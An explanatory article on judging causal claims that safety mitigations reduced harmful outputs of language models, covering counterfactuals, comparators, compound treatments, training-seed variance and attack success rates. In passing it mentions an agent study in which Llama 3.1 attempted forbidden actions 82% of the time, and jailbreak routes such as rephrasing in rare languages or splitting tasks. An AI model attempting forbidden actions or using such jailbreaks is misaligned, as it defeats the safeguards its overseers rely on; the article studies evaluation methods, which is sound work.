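# Stating the counterfactual in AI safety evaluations: how to judge claims that a mitigation reduced harmful outputs

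## What does "the mitigation reduced harmful outputs" claim?

Developers of large language models often report that a change to a model, or to the software around it, reduced its harmful outputs. This is a causal claim, because it compares what happened with the change to what would have happened without it, which statisticians call the counterfactual. Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation they use for it in his 1923 work on agricultural field trials, and Donald Rubin popularised it in the 1970s (*An introduction to Causal Modelling*, 2025). People who evaluate AI systems have begun to use this notation too. One resulting recommendation is that authors should state their counterfactual, and how they think harmful outputs arise, clearly enough for a reader to check the claim.

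### Mitigations, judges and attack success rates

A mitigation is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to reduce harmful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model on human feedback to give answers that raters score highly, or construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. They can also leave the model unchanged and filter what users send or what the model returns. The comparisons a developer can make depend on how easily they can remove the mitigation. They can switch off a filter in a moment, but to undo a decision about training data they have to train the model again.

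No sharp boundary separates harmful outputs from harmless ones, so each response needs a judge to classify it. The judge can be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. In *REINS* (2026), which tests a way of steering a model's internal features toward refusal, the judge is the model GPT-4o-mini. A response that opens with a disclaimer and then gives usable dangerous detail counts as harmful. Empty or incoherent text goes into a separate category, "collapse", so output from a mitigation that merely breaks the model doesn't count as refusal.

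Many evaluations summarize these verdicts as an attack success rate. An attack is an attempt to make a model comply with a request it ought to refuse, often by means of a jailbreak, which uses wording or formatting to get past the safeguards. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name is slightly misleading because the rate is normally the share of attack goals that succeeded. If the goal is to get a guide to building a phishing website, an evaluator can try once, or try hundreds of times and record a success if any attempt works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions are often ambiguous on such points.

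### Three claims in one sentence

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a filter in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The filter uses Jev, a decision model that returns the probability that a prompt is harmful, and blocks every prompt that scores 0.5 or more. On 720 prompts that two benchmarks label harmful, the language model alone answered 527 (73.2%). With the filter, it answered 17 (2.4%).

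Someone who sums this up as "the filter reduced harmful outputs" might mean only that the number was lower. That is a descriptive claim about these prompts, this model and this way of counting, and it can be checked from the tallies alone.

They might mean that the filter caused the drop. The evidence for this causal claim is strong here, because the prompts and the underlying model were the same in both conditions.

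Or they might mean that the system is safer, which is an evaluative claim and much harder to establish. The filter also raised refusals on 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 3 to 27. "Answered" meant that a response reached the user and contained none of 14 refusal phrases, so an answer was not necessarily harmful. A co-author read 40 of the unfiltered answers and found 34 harmful and 6 safe. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which is abstract and can't be. The count of answered prompts is a criterion and safety is a construct, so a further argument has to connect the two.

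That argument can fail even when the causal claim holds. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test condition in which Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions 82% of the time while only 41% took effect, because external guardrails stopped the rest. The guardrails reduced harmful effects, but whether the whole system should be called safe depends on how much one trusts them to work next time if the model keeps attempting forbidden actions.

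Chouldechova and colleagues make similar distinctions, except that they put the inferential claim between the descriptive and the evaluative. An inferential claim generalises from the cases tested to a wider population. A causal claim usually requires this step too, but a generalisation can be established without identifying a cause. For example, a large survey might show that this year's model gives fewer harmful answers than last year's across all its users, without showing which of fifty changes was responsible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten leading models on public evidence. It appropriately calls this comparison descriptive and reserves causal inference for studies that hold model versions and test protocol fixed.

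### Ten prompts, with and without a filter

A toy example makes the causal claim exact. It has ten prompts and a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. The system with the filter is a = 1, and the system without it, the comparator, is a = 0. For each prompt, the outcome Y(a) is 1 if the output under condition a would be harmful and 0 if it would not. Each prompt therefore has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0).

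| Prompts | What the filter does | Y(0) | Y(1) | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | blocks | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5, 6 | lets through | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7, 8, 10 | lets through | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the filter's effect on each prompt. Its mean is the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over the prompts. Six outputs in ten are harmful without the filter and two in ten are harmful with it, so the average effect is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, a fall of 40 percentage points.

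The filter blocked prompt 9, but the model would have given a harmless response anyway, so the block prevented no harmful output. The same thing happened many times in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's data. Their filter blocked 698 of the 720 prompts labelled harmful, and a company could truthfully announce that it had stopped 698 harmful requests. But the model alone had refused 188 of those, so the filter changed the outcome for the other 510, which is the drop from 527 answers to 17. A count of blocks leaves out the counterfactual, which is what the model would have done without the filter, and here it would overstate the effect by more than a third.

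### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Statisticians distinguish between the estimand, the estimator and the estimate, any of which might be meant by "the result". The estimand is the quantity a study sets out to learn. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as whatever would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The estimator is the procedure that approximates the estimand from data, and the estimate is the resulting number. In the filter study, the estimator is the share of prompts answered with the filter minus the share answered without it, and the estimate is −70.8 percentage points.

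The estimand depends on how the prompts are weighted. Of the 720 prompts, 520 come from the AdvBench benchmark, where the filter cut answers by 66.7 points, and 200 come from the unsafe half of XSTest, where it cut them by 81.5. The published reduction of 70.8 points weights every prompt equally, so AdvBench counts for more because it is larger. Weighting the two benchmarks equally gives 74.1 points. Both are valid averages over different collections of prompts. The effect on what real customers type is a third estimand that might be far from both, and more runs on the same 720 prompts would not help estimate it.

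In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart ask quantitative researchers to define this target precisely and independently of any statistical model. Otherwise, the statistical procedure determines which question the study answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from medicine, where nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however large the trial, because the two rates estimate different things. They find that researchers regularly make this mistake when comparing attack success rates.

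### What an outcome model is

To say anything about the condition that did not occur, an author needs some view of what produces the outcome. An outcome model is a stated account of how the outcome depends on the mitigation, the prompt, the user or attacker, and chance. In its general form:

Y = f(mitigation, prompt, user, chance)

The toy example used such a model without announcing it. Let B be 1 if the filter blocks a prompt and 0 if it does not. Then

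Y(1) = (1 − B) × Y(0)

In this formula, a blocked prompt yields no harm, and any other prompt yields the same output it would have yielded without the filter. The filter therefore can never make an output worse, and its benefit equals the share of all prompts that are blocked and would otherwise have caused harm. The formula also leaves out what users do after being blocked, so it implicitly assumes that they give up.

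Cognetti and Krishnamachari relied on the same model, as their method section shows. They generated and stored one response per prompt, then used the stored responses and scores to work out what each filter setting would have delivered. This method is sound for a filter outside the model, because the filter cannot change the text of a response it lets through. It would fail for safety training, which changes the model itself and so could change every response.

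An outcome measure is what the evaluator records, such as the presence of a refusal phrase, and an outcome model is an account of why that record comes out as it does. The model contains more than a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) defines a structural causal model as a graph, which shows which variables feed into which, together with a set of functions, which show how. The functions are needed because an arrow from "filter" to "harm" doesn't show whether the filter lowers harm or raises it. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives such a function for medicine, in which the patient's health depends on background characteristics, the test result, the treatment and random noise.

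Predictive models are the likeliest source of confusion, since they too take in prompts and give out probabilities of harm. Suppose long prompts draw harmful outputs more often than short ones. A model could use length to predict harm quite accurately, and yet a cap on length might prevent nothing, if long prompts are dangerous only because elaborate jailbreaks take many words. High predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect, as Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, put it. (Statisticians also use "outcome model" in a narrower sense, for a regression that predicts each potential outcome from background variables. *The impact of extracurricular education on socioeconomic mobility in Japan* (2025) explains the method and warns that it depends heavily on getting the form of the regression right. Such a regression is one way of writing the wider account down.)

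Anyone who reports that a mitigation reduced harmful outputs should say which condition they compare it with, what they counted as harmful, which prompts and users the claim covers, and what outcome model they rely on for the side of the comparison they did not observe. They should be specific enough that a sceptical reader can point to one assumption and dispute it. Joshi and colleagues similarly want researchers who study the inner workings of models to name the estimand and the class of interventions behind every claim. For a filter tested on a fixed list of prompts, this takes a few sentences and may feel pedantic, but it matters far more when nobody can run the comparison condition.

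### The fundamental problem, and why software softens it

In most sciences nobody can fill in both columns of a table like the one above. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: we can never observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so we can never observe the effect itself. In Holland's example, a fourth-grade child spends the year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. In June the child has a test score under the programme they took and none under the other.

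Suppose each of the ten prompts, like that child, could be used only once. If prompts 1 to 5 happen to arrive before the filter goes live and prompts 6 to 10 after, the harmful share falls from five in five to one in five, so the filter appears to have an effect of −80 percentage points. If instead prompts 1 to 5 go through the filter and 6 to 10 do not, the share is one in five in both groups, and the filter appears to have no effect. The true average effect is −40 points in both cases. Holland calls the raw difference between the groups the prima facie causal effect. It can be this far from the true effect whenever the groups differ to begin with.

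Holland describes two solutions to this problem. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect across many units instead of the effect on each one. If a coin flip decides which prompts meet the filter, the two groups differ only by chance, and with enough prompts those differences become negligible. The scientific solution is to assume that the unit stays the same from one trial to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch and concludes that it turned on the light is assuming that the room would respond the same way at any moment (temporal stability) and that the earlier trial had no lasting effect (causal transience). The inference fails if the bulb has been flickering on its own.

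A developer can test a filter by sending a model a prompt with the filter off, then starting a new session and sending the same model the identical prompt with the filter on. The new session carries no memory of the first unless somebody builds that in. Such a comparison is almost never possible in medicine, and it lets researchers test causal hunches they would otherwise have to argue about. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), investigators propose explanations for odd model behaviour, then edit the prompt to see whether the behaviour goes away. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. Other edits the investigator had thought worth trying changed how often the behaviour occurred by 15 percentage points or less.

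The bulb does flicker somewhat, though. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs of one prompt can differ with nothing changed. Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Potential Outcomes*, a set of lecture slides, handles this by treating each run of each problem as its own unit. The fundamental problem then returns in full for the single run. What one can estimate is the effect on a given problem i, averaged over runs r:

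τᵢ = Eᵣ[Yᵢᵣ(1)] − Eᵣ[Yᵢᵣ(0)]

The verdict on a prompt can change between runs of the same model. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how cost-saving changes in serving a model affect its safety, reran the original model on the same prompts in shuffled order. With an attack that dictates how the answer must begin, the attack success rate was 5.51% in both runs, but twelve prompts changed verdict, six in each direction. With an attack that forbids the usual phrases of refusal, the rate rose from 9.96% to 10.38%, as five responses became harmful and three became safe. If six responses in such a test became safe after a mitigation, the mitigation might still have had no effect.

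### Where the counterfactual goes missing again

Rerunning prompts works when both systems exist. If safety training is the last stage, the developer probably still has the model from just before that stage and can test the two side by side. If the mitigation was to remove virology papers from the original training data, the comparator is a model that nobody trained. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining for every candidate mix of data is often infeasible, and that developers fall back on heuristics and small-scale experiments. A claim about the large model then needs an outcome model that extrapolates from the small ones. This extrapolation calls for some caution because, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the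 capabilities that emerge, and filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Live deployment also removes the comparator. If a company switches on a filter for everyone in March, it can't observe how many harmful outputs April would have had without the filter. Running the old and new systems at the same time helps only if the company assigns users to them at random. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes that model look worse than the smaller one. Similarly, if a company applies its strictest filter to its most suspicious accounts, the logs may show more harmful outputs with that filter than without it. Engineers who investigate outages already ask what would have happened had the team acted differently. *Causal Software Engineering* (2026) proposes benchmarks, built from records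 of deployments, rollbacks and their results, to test whether any method can answer that question reliably.

Attackers are harder still to account for, because they respond to the mitigation. Testing on a fixed list of prompts leaves out this response, as does the formula Y(1) = (1 − B) × Y(0). The people behind the four harmful prompts that the toy filter blocked might try again in a less common language or split the task into innocent-looking pieces, both of which the *International AI Safety Report* lists as known jailbreaks. If two of the four succeed, four goals in ten end in harm instead of two, and the filter's effect shrinks from −40 points to −20. The filter and every entry in the original table are unchanged, but the table no longer describes what people do.

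Attackers also learn from one another. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* states that potential outcomes are well defined only if one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment other units receive. Statisticians call a violation of this condition interference. If users who encounter the filter find a wording that defeats it and post it online, the next user's outcome depends on how many people encountered the filter earlier. Y(1) for that user then has no single value until someone specifies how widely and for how long the company has deployed the filter.

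## Reduced compared with what?

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut by 65% to 80% the responses that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. The announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covers three areas: severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people or their own well-being. OpenAI measured the improvement in each area in three ways, and the results differ considerably.

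| Area | Fall in bad responses, production traffic (against GPT-5 of August 2025) | Fall in bad responses, clinicians' ratings (against GPT-4o) | Compliant responses, automated tests (previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5) | Fall in non-compliant responses, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

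OpenAI reported the automated tests as shares of good responses, so the last column converts them. In the mental health test, non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%. That is a fall of 65 percentage points, or 89% of the original 73. (The 65% in production traffic is a relative reduction, and it matches the 65 points only by coincidence.)

### Comparator, prompts or raters?

The headline reduction of 65% to 80% comes from production traffic and is relative to the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, which OpenAI identifies as the comparator only in a footnote. The automated tests use the same comparator, so it can't explain why mental health failures fell by 65% in production traffic and 89% in the tests. The difference must come from which conversations OpenAI looked at and how it graded them.

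OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to draw bad responses. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it built new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, then ran the August model on them retrospectively. This selection biases the comparison against the older model. Suppose two models each mishandle ten conversations in a hundred, but not the same ten. On a test made up of the first model's ten failures, the first model scores zero and the second scores ten out of ten, though neither is safer than the other. This effect could explain some of the rise from 27% to 92%. In the addendum's results for two self-harm tests that already existed when the August model launched, unsafe responses fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. These are reductions of 47% and 44%, compared with 61% on the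 self-harm test in the October announcement.

The clinicians' column is harder to interpret because the comparator, the conversations and the raters may all differ from those behind the production figures. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed about 1,800 responses and compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If the comparator were the only difference between this column and the production figures, the new model would have had 61% of GPT-4o's rate of bad mental health responses and 35% of August GPT-5's. August GPT-5's rate would then have been about 1.7 times GPT-4o's, and part of October's improvement would have reversed a regression. Alternatively, the clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders. Clinicians' ratings of the August model would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports their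 results only against GPT-4o.

### Why a percentage needs a baseline

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second report of this kind, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It reported that safe responses "improved by 50%" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not give the rate before or after.

If safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, failures fell from 40% to 10%, a cut of 75%. If they rose from 20% to 30%, failures fell from 80% to 70%, a cut of only 12.5%. Both are improvements of 50%. In general, if the safe share starts at s and rises by a proportion g, failures fall by the proportion

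g × s / (1 − s)

With g = 0.5, the cut in failures can range from almost nothing, when s is tiny, to 100%, when s is two thirds. OpenAI might instead have meant an increase of 50 percentage points, say from 30% to 80%, which would cut failures by 71%.

The smaller improvement could even be more important. In the same tests, safe responses in conversations about harming others improved by 16%. That could mean a rise from 80% to 92.8%, which would remove 64% of failures, about five times the proportion removed by a rise from 20% to 30%.

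A percentage reduction in failures has a similar problem, since it doesn't show how many failures there were. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania, which is 100 in every million. If the August model responded badly to 20 of those 100, a 65% reduction would prevent 13 bad responses per million messages. If it responded badly to 2, the same reduction would prevent about one. OpenAI published the prevalence and the relative reduction, but not the starting rate of bad responses in production, which readers need to calculate the absolute reduction. With the failure rate for each condition, a reader can calculate both the absolute and the relative reduction.

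### Five comparators

A mitigation has no single effect to discover, because each comparator defines a different estimand. At least five comparators are useful in practice.

One baseline is the same system without the mitigation. This comparison measures what the mitigation adds to the other protections already in place, so the result depends heavily on those protections. The small model behind Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter refused 188 of 720 harmful prompts by itself. With a model that refused 700 of them, the same filter could have prevented at most 20 answers. An author who writes "without the mitigation" should therefore list the protections that remained.

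A company deciding whether to release an update needs to compare it with the version users would otherwise have, but there may be several previous versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety documentation for an August 2026 ChatGPT update, reports tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into unsafe responses about self-harm. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded acceptably 90.1% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 83.9% in its original version and 96.7% after a June update. The new model's rate of unsafe responses was therefore 39% lower than the original version's but three times the June version's. OpenAI compared the new model with the June version, which was the right choice for a release decision, and reported a statistically significant regression, although its online experiments showed no such increase in unsafe responses. OpenAI also warns readers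 not to compare these scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anyone who uses an old version as a comparator therefore has to rerun it on the current test.

A developer who already plans to address a problem will want to compare a new mitigation with an alternative, not just with doing nothing. The new method can be better than nothing and still reduce harmful outputs less than a cheaper one. *DACE* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and compares this method with an earlier one called MAGIC.

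A placebo change resembles the mitigation in every respect except the supposed active ingredient. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used one to study a harm rather than a mitigation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular purpose, often makes it more willing to fulfil harmful requests, even if the new data are innocuous. To test whether the content of the data or the procedure was responsible, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two sets of ordinary questions, once with answers written by people and once with answers the model had generated itself. Training on its own answers did far less damage, so the content was mostly responsible. On one dataset, the model even became slightly safer after a first pass through its own answers. A developer who added safety training and compared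 the result with the original model might have mistaken such an improvement for an effect of the safety data.

The last comparator is a matched training run, which uses the same starting model, amount of training and settings but leaves out the content being tested. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a technique in which developers train a model on documents about the values they want it to have, after general pretraining and before teaching it to act as an assistant. In their test, the model assigns crews to trade runs in a fictional shipping office. One group of models read documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, another read about dispatchers who maximise profit, and the control group read the same number of tokens (pieces of words) of unrelated text. All three groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the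 charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew.

When the two motives favoured different crews, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter, 37% after reading unrelated text and 5% after reading about profit. The charter documents raised that rate by 53 percentage points compared with unrelated text and by 85 compared with the profit documents. Without the unrelated-text control, nobody could have told how much of the 85-point difference came from the profit documents lowering the rate.

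Baines and colleagues then changed 2% of the later examples to favour profit over the charter. Charter choices fell to 13% for the charter group and 5% for the control group, which left an effect of 8 points. An author who reports the effect of one training stage should therefore also say what training came after it.

### Compound treatments

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* describes the routing as part of the same launch as the model update. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction in bad responses in production traffic to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The routing might also have changed which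 conversations the default model received. If so, even perfect counts of its bad responses before and after would come from different mixes of users.

Statisticians call a package like this a compound treatment. The effect of the whole package is a valid estimand, and probably the one that matters most to ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't measure what another company would gain from copying the training alone. That gain may depend on whether the company already has the routing. Suppose 10% of responses are bad with neither the new training nor the new routing, 6% with the training alone, 5% with the routing alone and 4% with both. Then the training cuts bad responses by 40% if the company adds it first (from 10% to 6%) and by 20% if the routing is already there (from 5% to 4%).

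The model update may have included changes besides the work on distress. The addendum reports scores in nine categories unrelated to mental distress, such as hate, extremism and personal data. Unsafe responses became rarer in eight of them, and the average rate over all nine fell from 19.6% to 14.6%, or by about a quarter. In one category of sexual content, the rate fell by 58%, more than on either of the older self-harm tests. Perhaps training the model to handle distress carefully made it more careful in general. Or perhaps OpenAI changed other things between August and October, and the self-harm scores would have improved somewhat without the work on distress. An evaluator could allow for such changes by subtracting the average drop in the untargeted categories from the drop in the targeted ones. On the older self-harm tests, that would leave about 1 of 6 percentage points and 3.5 of 8.5.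 These estimates are too low if the distress training also made the model safer in the other categories, because the subtraction would then remove part of its effect.

Asking about a well-defined intervention avoids such puzzles. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) take this idea from epidemiology in *Compared to What?*. Most treatments come in more than one version. If every version would lead to the same outcome, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance, the version need not be stated. Otherwise, "the effect of the treatment" has no unique value and the intervention is ill-defined. For example, "We strengthened our safeguards" describes an ill-defined intervention, while "We added this paragraph to the system prompt and kept the model, the filter and the sampling settings as they were" describes one that is well-defined, or close to it.

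Following the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán, Yang and colleagues list three responses to an ill-defined intervention. Researchers can describe the intervention more narrowly until the remaining variation no longer matters. They can carry it out in several ways and show that the effect is stable. They can also state the conditions under which an average effect over the versions is meaningful, and then estimate it.

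OpenAI's May 2026 report takes the narrow approach once. Its headline improvements reflect the combined effect of new policies, new training and "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs over from earlier conversations. To check for side effects in everyday chats, OpenAI compared responses with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. The comparator is clear for that component and outcome. The same comparison for unsafe responses would have shown how much the summaries contributed to the headline improvements.

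### What a paraphrase can do

Even the smallest change to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the meaning. Yang and colleagues studied counterfactual prompting, in which researchers edit one fact in a prompt and attribute any change in the answer to that fact. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical cases from a medical exam benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. It also changed its answer in 14.1% of cases when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

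They then revisited a published study, MedPerturb, which had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They used 100 case descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as lab tests. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases or added colourful language. For each edit, they generated a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. This matching matters because edits that alter more of the text change more answers. On the question about managing at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of answers, and those that altered 60% flipped 14%.

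Across two Llama models and five measures of change, the edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in 5 of 120 tests. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Comparing the edit with reruns of the unchanged prompt would have been a much weaker check. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed significantly more change than reruns did, but only 2 of those 14 remained significant when compared with the paraphrase.

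Yang and colleagues checked whether the paraphrase comparison could detect a real effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking the smaller model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped 87% of the time, 84 points more than with a paraphrase. In a separate experiment on short biographies, they found a small but clear tendency to associate men with being professors rather than nurses. A null result from their method still doesn't prove that an effect is absent, because the medical samples were small and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect.

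None of these experiments tested a mitigation, but many mitigations are edits to a prompt. If a developer adds a 200-word safety instruction and jailbreaks succeed less often, the instruction may have worked because of what it asks for, or because any 200 words would have disrupted jailbreaks tuned to the original prompt. The developer can find out by adding 200 words of neutral text instead. Yang and colleagues used a neutral sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment," as a second baseline in the clinical cases.

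### What a chat template can do

Researchers who compare a model before and after safety training can introduce a second change without noticing. Chat models receive text in a template, whose markers separate what the user wrote from what the model wrote. The base model, from before the chat training, normally receives plain text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examined what this does to studies of a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. If h stands for the activations, the obvious before-and-after difference splits into two parts:

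h_trained(chat) − h_base(plain) = [h_trained(chat) − h_base(chat)] + [h_base(chat) − h_base(plain)]

The first bracket is the effect of training with the format held constant. The second is the effect of the template on a model without that training, and the obvious comparison wrongly includes this effect.

Nakamura ran base and trained versions of three models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each with and without the template, and measured effective rank. This is roughly the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of the change in activations. A low effective rank would mean that safety training makes a simple change that an attacker could easily undo. The obvious comparison overstated effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.2 for Qwen and 2.0 for Gemma.

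Using the template on both sides fixed the rank but did not isolate the safety-specific part of the change, because training also shifts how models process harmless requests. To remove that shift, Nakamura used difference-in-differences, subtracting the average trained-minus-base difference on harmless requests from the trained-minus-base difference on harmful ones. This brought the main direction of change much closer to the "refusal direction" that earlier researchers had identified in activations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from between 0.18 and 0.39 to between 0.50 and 0.86.

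Nakamura also used a placebo, which was to remove three random directions from the model's activations. Removing the three main directions of change from Gemma's activations lowered its refusals of harmful prompts from 99% to zero, while the placebo left them at 99%. The effect was much weaker for Llama, whose refusals fell from 97% to 80%, compared with 94% under the placebo.

The factors of 2 to 4 are for activations, so they don't show how far a template would distort an attack success rate. But anyone who compares the number of harmful outputs from a base model given plain text with the number from a safety-trained model given a template could make the same mistake.

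### One training run per condition

Training a model involves chance. A random seed fixes the order of the examples and sometimes the initial weights, so the same recipe with another seed produces a somewhat different model. A training recipe is therefore also a treatment with many versions. If researchers train one model with the mitigation and one without, the difference they observe is

τ + (u₁ − u₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

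Here τ is the average effect of the recipe, u₁ and u₀ are the chance variation in the two training runs, and e₁ and e₀ are the errors from testing each model on a limited number of outputs. Using more test prompts shrinks the e terms but not the u terms. If chance variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of 4.2 points. With five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 1.9 points.

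Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition because further runs were too expensive, which they list as a limitation. They scored each model on 3,000 decisions, enough to estimate that model's behaviour to within about two points, but not to show how much another training run would differ. Their control models based on Gemma-3-27B, trained on between 5 and 190 million tokens, chose the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, in order of amount. The different amounts could explain some of this 17-point range, but the rates follow no sensible trend. With 5 million tokens, the model trained on charter documents chose the charter 8 points more often than its control (48% to 40%), which could easily be chance. The 32-point difference with 190 million tokens (75% to 43%) is much harder to attribute to chance, and the 53-point effect in GLM-4.5-Air is harder still.

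Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much chance in training affects a model's safety. They pretrained small models on 25 data recipes, with three runs per recipe, and gave each the same safety training with two different seeds, for a total of 150 models. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. The uncertainty is large (the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%), but by these estimates about half of the variation between models came from factors no developer chose. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, five models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests.

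Some papers do repeat training runs. *DACE* reports three runs each of its own method and a rival method on one model. The differences in safety were ten to a hundred times the spread between runs, but the ranking of the two methods on following instructions and answering harmless requests was noise. Most of its other tables use single runs. *SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be both safe and helpful, lacked the resources to retrain every model, so it draws five sets of responses from each of two trained models. It acknowledges that this does not replace retraining with several seeds. In the terms above, it measures part of e and leaves u unknown.

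*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in Greek, found that accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data or recipe changes it tested. It recommends repeating the baseline run once before testing any changes.

Variation between training runs matters more when the claim is about a method than when it is about a single model. OpenAI's October figures are about one released model, and its users are not affected by how other runs might have turned out. A developer who copied the training and expected the same reduction would be affected.

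## Which outputs count as harmful, and how are they counted?

Two evaluators can test the same pair of systems and report very different reductions in harmful outputs. One may count every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, while the other counts only answers with usable detail. They may also differ in whether they send each request once or a hundred times. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the conditions under which two attack success rates can be compared, and these apply directly to rates measured with and without a mitigation.

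### The parts of a threat model

They start from a threat model, a computer security term for a description of what attackers want and can do. Theirs has three parts. The success criteria, s, define which responses to a request count as undesirable. The goal distribution, D, describes the harmful requests of interest and how common each one is. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints. An evaluator who allows several attempts at each goal also needs an aggregation rule, which combines the verdicts on those attempts into one verdict on the goal.

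Together these define an estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. With one attempt per goal, it is

α(a) = P[s(Rₐ, G) = 1]

where G is a request drawn from D and Rₐ is the response of the system under condition a. In the language of potential outcomes, s is the rule that decides whether Y(a) is 1 or 0.

Nobody can apply s perfectly or test every request in D, so evaluators use a judge in place of s and a list of prompts in place of D. A comparison of attack success rates is therefore meaningful if the two estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the judge and prompts measure them accurately (measurement validity).

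A list of prompts can fail the second condition because the prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten prompts on political activities, they found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, with seven borderline. If a developer trained a model to refuse all ten, its attack success rate would fall, but much of the change would consist of refusing reasonable questions. (Even a list of truly harmful prompts may differ from what people send to a deployed system.)

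Comparing categories of harm raises a similar problem. A mitigation might appear to work better against hate speech than against crime only because the hate speech prompts were easier to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues note that evaluators have no principled way to match the difficulty of prompts across categories, and often don't try to.

### One success in 392 attempts

Their main example of conceptual incoherence comes from a 2023 paper that compared two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for the older one. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge classified that response as harmful. For the older method, they generated one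 response per prompt.

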